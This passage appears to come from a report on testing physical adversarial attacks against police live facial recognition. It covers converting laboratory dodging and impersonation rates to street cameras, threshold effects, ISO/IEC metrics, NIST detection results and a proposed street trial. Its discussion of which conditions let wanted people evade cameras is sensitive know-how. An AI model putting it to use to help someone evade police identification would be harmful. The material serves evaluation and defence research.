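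A lamppost camera gets more predictable light than the cameras on a van, which the crew has to adjust to the sun and shade at each new parking place. The lamppost camera faces the same way every day, so the operator can learn when low sun shines into the lens or leaves half of each face in shadow, and can tune the detection settings for those hours. The Cardiff breakdown suggests that such tuning helps a good deal. Predictability can also help an attacker, who would have to prepare for only one height, one direction and one set of lamps. But the mounting is not always permanent, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes the cameras as temporary fixtures.

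The number of cameras may matter more than their height. In June 2026, the Metropolitan Police planned to bring static cameras to Soho and the West End by the end of the year. In October, the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported in *لندن تراقب وجوه المتسوقين في شارع أكسفورد لتعزيز الأمـن وملاحقة المطلوبين* (2026) that police were preparing to run hundreds of fixed cameras with live recognition on Oxford Street. The laboratory's subjects had walked past two cameras there. With hundreds, the system would have many chances to recognise someone walking the length of the street, from different sides and in different light. If misses were independent and each camera missed 11% of people on the watchlist, two cameras together would miss about 1%. The clustering in the 2022 data suggests a smaller gain, because the next camera often misses the same person.

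## Turning laboratory success rates into estimates for a street camera

A street camera gets many chances to recognise each passer-by, misses some people anyway and searches a long list at a strict threshold. Laboratory success rates rarely account for these differences. Simple arithmetic can correct for each one, but only with assumptions about things the laboratory studies did not measure. The arithmetic does not correct for outdoor light or distance, so the estimates below assume the street camera sees the wearer as clearly as the laboratory camera did.

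### From one image to a whole walk

Assume first that one matching frame is enough for an alert, as with Corsight's software, which keeps the best score from each appearance. A dodger then has to avoid a match in every frame. If the attack works in a share *p* of frames and the frames are independent, it works in all *n* frames of a walk with probability

*pⁿ*

An impersonator needs only one success, which has probability

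1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

Someone takes about 3 seconds to walk 4 metres through the zone of recognition, which gives 30 frames if the software uses 10 per second. The table applies the formulas to three rates from the 2016 eyeglass experiment. Its middle rows assume that neighbouring frames are so alike that the 30 count as only 3 or 10 independent looks at the face.

| Independent looks per walk | Dodging, 97.2% per image | Dodging, 80% per image | Impersonation, 16% per image |
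|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all 30 frames alike) | 97% | 80% | 16% |
| 3 | 92% | 51% | 41% |
| 10 | 75% | 11% | 83% |
| 30 (all frames independent) | 43% | 0.1% | 99.5% |

Frames from one walk are neither fully independent nor identical. Neighbouring frames share the same light, pose and blur, but over a whole walk the face grows larger and the camera's view of it changes. Failures may also cluster. If the attack failed whenever the wearer lifted his chin, he would be recognisable on every walk in which he did so, and the average over photos would not reveal this. Researchers who film people walking could avoid the problem by publishing the result for each frame in order, so that readers could count the walks on which the wearer was recognised.

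The number of matching frames needed to trigger an alert matters as much as the similarity between frames. In their corridor test, Zolfi and colleagues required 7 matching frames in a window of 10. Under that rule, an attack that works in 80% of independent frames would succeed on at least 98% of 30-frame walks, compared with 0.1% if a single match triggered an alert. If all the frames were alike, the rate would be 80% under both rules, so similarity between frames helps a person evading recognition when one match is enough but hurts them when seven are needed.

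The impersonation column ignores the match threshold. With the 2016 team's threshold, the same impersonation succeeded in none of 31 photos, and if the threshold blocks every frame, a longer walk doesn't help the impersonator. But even if the photos were independent, 31 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% at the 95% confidence level. At 9% per frame, the chance of at least one success in 30 independent frames is 94%.

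The model's scores can help settle such cases. Sharif and colleagues report that the model gave this target an average probability of 0.33, against a threshold of 0.85. For the other impersonation that worked about one time in six, the average was 0.08 against a threshold of 0.90. Both averages are so far below their thresholds that the attacks seem unlikely to succeed often on a longer walk, at least under the same conditions.

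### Misses that the attack did not cause

Suppose that the system recognises wanted people on 89% of walks when they wear plain glasses, about the overall rate in the British summer tests, and on 30% when they wear patterned ones. The raw dodging rate is 70%. But the system would have missed 11% of the walks anyway, so the pattern accounts for

89 − 30 = 59 percentage points

If the pattern never helps the system recognise someone it would otherwise miss, then the pattern prevented recognition in 59 of every 89 walks that would have led to it, or 66%. The correction is larger where the system performs worse. If the baseline recognition rate were 50.7%, as measured in Chelmsford, and the glasses still had a raw dodging rate of 70%, the pattern would account for only 21 points of that rate.

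Studies often publish attack success rates without correcting for faces the system would have missed anyway. Wang and colleagues note that several studies report a recognition rate and treat the remainder as the attack success rate, which attributes every miss to the attack.

A bare-face control is not enough to isolate the effect of a pattern printed on glasses, because the glasses also cover skin. If the system recognised 89% of bare faces, 75% of faces in plain glasses and 30% in patterned ones, the glasses themselves would account for 14 percentage points of the drop and the pattern for 45. Anyone can put on plain glasses, and a supplier might recover those 14 points by training the software on more people who wear them. Recovering the other 45 might require a defence against computed patterns.

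The plain version should have the same shape, size and material as the attack version. A third version with a random pattern in similar colours would show whether any busy design works equally well. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used such a control for their painted faces. Zolfi and colleagues used each participant as their own control, having them walk the corridor seven times under conditions that included a blue mask, a random pattern and prints of a man's and a woman's face.

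*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), a study of radio interference attacks, also compares each person's results with and without the attack. It counts the attack as successful for a person if their miss rate rises at all. A rise from 1% to 2% therefore counts as much as a rise from 1% to 100%, and an attack that did nothing could still "succeed" by chance for up to half of the people. The average fall in TPIR across people would be more informative. The tests also match frames from the same 8-second clip, which is much easier than matching a frame to an old custody photograph.

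### Thresholds and longer watchlists

A stricter threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder, so a laboratory rate applies to a street only if the thresholds are comparable. They usually are not. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) uses the threshold that gives each model its best accuracy on LFW, the public collection of photo pairs, where all three models exceed 99%. That is a reasonable way to decide whether two photos show the same person, but a watchlist system compares each passer-by with thousands of photos. If each comparison with a stranger's photo produces a false match with probability *f*, and the list has *N* photos, then

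FPIR = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᴺ*

This assumes that the comparisons are independent. If *f* were one in 1,000, a list of 2,300 photos, the usual length in Essex, would produce a false match for 90% of the people who are not on it.

When the result is small, the formula is close to *N* × *f*, so dividing a measured FPIR by *N* gives an estimate of *f*. The National Physical Laboratory measured an FPIR of 0.17% with 180,000 photos at a threshold of 55, which implies about one false match per 100 million comparisons between a walk and a photo. The projector study described earlier used a threshold that accepted one in 10,000 pairs of different people, which was strict for a laboratory test. The two figures are not exactly equivalent because a walk contains many frames, but this makes the street threshold even stricter by comparison. Impersonation rates from laboratory tests are therefore likely to be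 much too high for a street, while dodging rates are likely to be too low in this one respect.

Researchers can make the conversion easier by publishing similarity scores, as Zheng and colleagues did for their forehead stickers. A reader can then apply a street system's threshold to those scores, as long as the system uses the same model.

A longer watchlist also affects dodging, because the operator may raise the threshold to limit false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory found that raising Corsight's threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the FPIR. An operator who made the list ten times as long would therefore have to raise the threshold by about 12 points to avoid increasing the number of false alerts. In the 2022 recordings, raising it from 50 to 62 would have lowered the TPIR from 91.7% to about 84%, with no change in the appearance of the people on the list.

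If the operator keeps the same threshold, a longer watchlist raises the chance that someone wearing an attack pattern triggers an alert under another person's name. This chance is tiny for ordinary passers-by at threshold 55, but it could be higher for the wearer, because a pattern that makes her face less like her own photo may make it more like someone else's. Many laboratory tests would count a match to the wrong person as successful dodging, but on a street it could bring an officer over to look at her.

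### What three wearers can show

In the 2022 police recordings, recognition rates varied between people with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Nobody has measured the corresponding spread for an attack on a street. If it were the same, the 95% interval for the average success rate of *k* people would be

average ± *t* × 18 / √*k*

The multiplier *t* comes from a standard statistical table. It is close to 2 for large groups but 4.3 for three people, because three results give a very poor estimate of how much people vary.

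| People tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±45 points |
| 10 | ±13 points |
| 20 | ±8 points |
| 30 | ±7 points |
| 100 | ±4 points |

The real spread could be larger. With frames of the normal size, the three wearers in the 2016 experiment dodged the ten-person model in 100%, 97% and 0% of photos. Their average is 66%, and an interval based on the spread among them covers every rate from 0% to 100%. Replacing the 0% with the 80% that Sharif achieved in larger frames gives 92% ± 27 points. The formula is rough for rates so close to 0% or 100%, but even with a better one, three people who all helped write the study are not a sample of the public.

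More walks by the same people narrow the interval only slightly. In the police data, part of the 18-point spread is chance variation over ten walks, and lasting differences between people would alone give a spread of about 16 points. If three people made 100 walks each instead of ten, the interval would shrink from ±45 to about ±40 points. Thirty people making ten walks each would also produce 300 walks, but with an interval of ±7 points.

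### What the international standards measure

The National Physical Laboratory followed ISO/IEC 19795, an international standard for measuring the accuracy of biometric systems. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), part 3 of a separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107, covers presentation attacks. These are attempts to interfere with a biometric system through what a person shows to its sensor. The attacker may be an impostor, who wants to match somebody else's reference photo, or a concealer, who wants to avoid matching their own.

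*Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024), a set of slides by the head of the responsible ISO working group, gives watchlists as the typical setting for concealment and lists departing from the standard pose among the methods. A wanted person who deliberately looks at the pavement would therefore count as a concealer, even without an accessory.

The standard has separate measures for the two aims and for two kinds of system. Each measure is a share of the attempts made with one type of object, such as one design of glasses.

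| Aim | One-to-one check, as at a passport gate | Search of a list, as on a street |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment (dodging) | CAPRR: the system rejects the wearer | CAPNIR: the system does not return the wearer's identity or, in some uses, returns nobody |
| Impersonation | IAPAR: the system accepts the wearer as the target | IAPIR: the system returns the target's identity or, in some uses, anybody |

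CAPNIR is the measure that most closely matches dodging a street camera. It has two versions, and only the first counts an alert under the wrong name as a success for the attacker. If 100 walks in patterned glasses led to 30 correct alerts, 5 alerts under another name and 65 with no alert, the first version would give 70% and the second 65%. The second fits street surveillance better because, as ISO/IEC explain, a person on a block-list may want no result at all, to avoid a human operator's attention. Neither version subtracts the misses that would have happened without the attack, so a test also needs a control in which people wear plain accessories.

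A street test needs both standards because they deal with different uncertainties. ISO/IEC 19795 suits questions about people because the error rate for a large, representative group should not change much if testers recruit another such group. Nobody can draw a representative sample of all possible attack objects, such as glasses, stickers and masks. ISO/IEC warn that error rates for one set of objects may not apply to another, that a different laboratory may not reproduce them, and that small changes to hardware or software can make old measurements useless. These warnings concern software that detects attacks, but they also apply to recognition itself. For example, the fabric face coverings described earlier lost most of their effect on white and brown volunteers when the researchers switched to newer models.

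An example in the standard shows why results for different objects should not be averaged. One system detects 90% of attacks overall but always misses one of the ten types tested, while another detects 85% of every type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the missed type can defeat it every time.

### Software that looks for attacks

A police force might try to catch people evading face recognition with software that detects disguises instead of identities. Testers report two error rates for such software. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that it mistakes for ordinary faces, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of ordinary faces that it flags as attacks. Neither rate measures recognition, so the recognition system may still identify someone wearing glasses that the software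 fails to flag.

NIST tested 82 algorithms for detecting attacks on face recognition, only 27 of which also had a function for detecting evasion (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). With false flags limited to 1% of ordinary photos, the best algorithm missed no protective face masks and 5% of flexible silicone masks. For one undisclosed type of attack, the best evasion detector missed 62%. The best impersonation detector missed only 13% of the same 619 pictures, so the miss rate can depend heavily on whether an algorithm is looking for evasion or impersonation.

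NIST's test provides little evidence about street surveillance because the camera was in a fixed position and each picture showed one cooperative person near the centre with a neutral expression. The evasion test used only 209 videos of attacks, compared with thousands of still photos. NIST also did not name the attack types that were difficult for most software, so readers cannot tell whether computed patterns were among them.

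Even if the laboratory rates held on the street, false flags would be a serious problem. Suppose 35,000 people pass a camera in a day and ten of them are trying to evade it. Software that flags 1% of ordinary faces and misses 62% of attacks would flag about 350 ordinary passers-by and four evaders. It would detect protective masks more reliably, but many people wear those for health reasons, so most of the mask wearers it flagged would not be trying to evade the camera.

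A newer US government test found better results for one product, but it tested remote identity checks, in which a person submits a selfie. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 systems that required no action from the user met the test's limit for missed attacks. That system missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. On the street in the example, a false-flag rate of 0.5% would still mean about 175 innocent people flagged a day.

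### A test that could support a claim about streets

A convincing street test would measure results per person and count each walk as one attempt. One possible design uses 60 volunteers who took no part in developing the attack. Each walks with a bare face, in plain glasses and in patterned glasses, in random order. They do this twice by day and twice after dark, for a total of 12 walks per person and 720 overall.

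Four cameras film every walk, two at van height and two at lamppost height. At each height, one camera captures faces with about 60 pixels between the eyes and the other with about 30. This setup tests every accessory in every combination of light, camera angle and effective distance, and only the change of light requires extra walks. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend testing with different cameras, so a fuller version would repeat the recordings with a second camera model.

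The four recordings of a walk are not independent results, and neither are one person's 12 walks. The main result should therefore be the difference between each person's TPIR in plain glasses and in patterned ones, averaged over people. If those differences had a standard deviation of 40 points, which is a guess, 60 people would give an interval of about ±10 points. The interval for a single combination, such as the high camera after dark, would be wider.

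The 2022 police recordings are a practical model for the walks. Each volunteer wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned for every walk, and the route was long enough that a round trip took at least a minute. The volunteers were not on the live watchlist that day, so officers were not sent after them. The evaluators added their photos later, when they replayed the video. Testers can also replay the video to compare several products on the same walks, including products released years later.

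Before filming, the testers should publish the threshold, the alert rule, the length of the watchlist, the main comparison and the allowed reasons for discarding a walk. With eight combinations of light, height and distance, at least one may look impressive by chance, and a team that chooses its main result after filming could easily report that one.

The attack's designers should have no access to the cameras, the software or the test footage. They could visit the street, as anyone can, and would hand over the finished glasses before the first walk. Security testing usually assumes a worst case instead, in which the attacker always uses an object of the best possible quality. ISO/IEC consider this valid because it shows the minimum performance that a defence can guarantee against the objects tested. An operator may well want that figure, but it does not estimate how often a real passer-by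 would succeed, so a team that tests both kinds of glasses should report the two sets of results separately.

For each walk, the testers would record whether the system returned the right person, a wrong person or nobody. To measure false alerts, they would run a separate replay with the volunteers' photos removed from the watchlist, as in the police evaluations.

### What controlled tests can still do

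Laboratory researchers can argue that a street test shows whether an attack fails but not why. If patterned glasses stopped working after dark, the cause could be image noise, motion blur, the colour of the lamps or the headlights of passing cars. Changing one thing at a time is the best way to separate these causes. Zheng and colleagues used a camera rail because they thought people's poses on request were too hard to repeat for a fair comparison, and a street test could not control pose as closely.

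Controlled tests are also cheaper and can rule out weak designs before anyone organises 720 walks. For this, the ranking of the designs matters more than their exact success rates, and even the simulation by Borsukiewicz and colleagues produced a mostly correct ranking.

Laboratory results can even produce a street estimate if they cover all the conditions that occur there. The estimate is an average weighted by how common each condition is:

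street rate = sum of (share of walks in a condition × success rate in that condition)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of walks in even light, 40% in low sun and 10% under street lamps. If these conditions make up 50%, 30% and 20% of walks, the overall success rate is 40 + 12 + 2 = 54%. Without a test under street lamps, the overall rate could be between 52% and 72%. Tests of the published face attacks leave much larger gaps because they omit most daylight, darkness and distances beyond a metre. Testing under those conditions in a large hall or a closed outdoor site would improve street estimates considerably, even without a public trial.

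### Consent, law and publication

A public trial records people who have not agreed to take part. In the 2022 recordings, the volunteers gave informed consent, which also covered later evaluations of face recognition for policing. The Metropolitan Police kept a separate table linking their names to test numbers so that they could exercise their data rights. The estimated 132,000 passers-by did not consent. The evaluators held no identifying data about them, discarded the alerts they triggered and removed the face images from the results, but the software still had to process their faces.

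The police made those recordings during operations they were running anyway. A university team would need its own legal basis for filming, and UK data protection law gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people. In the European Union, the AI Act limits police use of live face recognition in public to a few purposes, and its research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Testing on a closed street with paid extras would avoid most of these problems. It would be less realistic, but the extras could reproduce much of the crowding and obstruction that caused misses on Oxford Street.

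Organisers who test patterned glasses during a live police operation would also have to brief the officers in advance, because the officers could otherwise order volunteers to take the glasses off. In parts of England and Wales where a senior officer has authorised it, police can order people to remove items worn mainly to conceal their identity.

Publishing a pattern that works could help people wanted by the police as well as other researchers. NIST published error rates for every type of attack but described only those that several developers could already detect well. A street test could similarly publish its rates, controls and conditions but give the pattern only to the supplier and to laboratories that agree to repeat the test. This would slow independent checking, a serious drawback because ISO/IEC warn that results may differ between laboratories.
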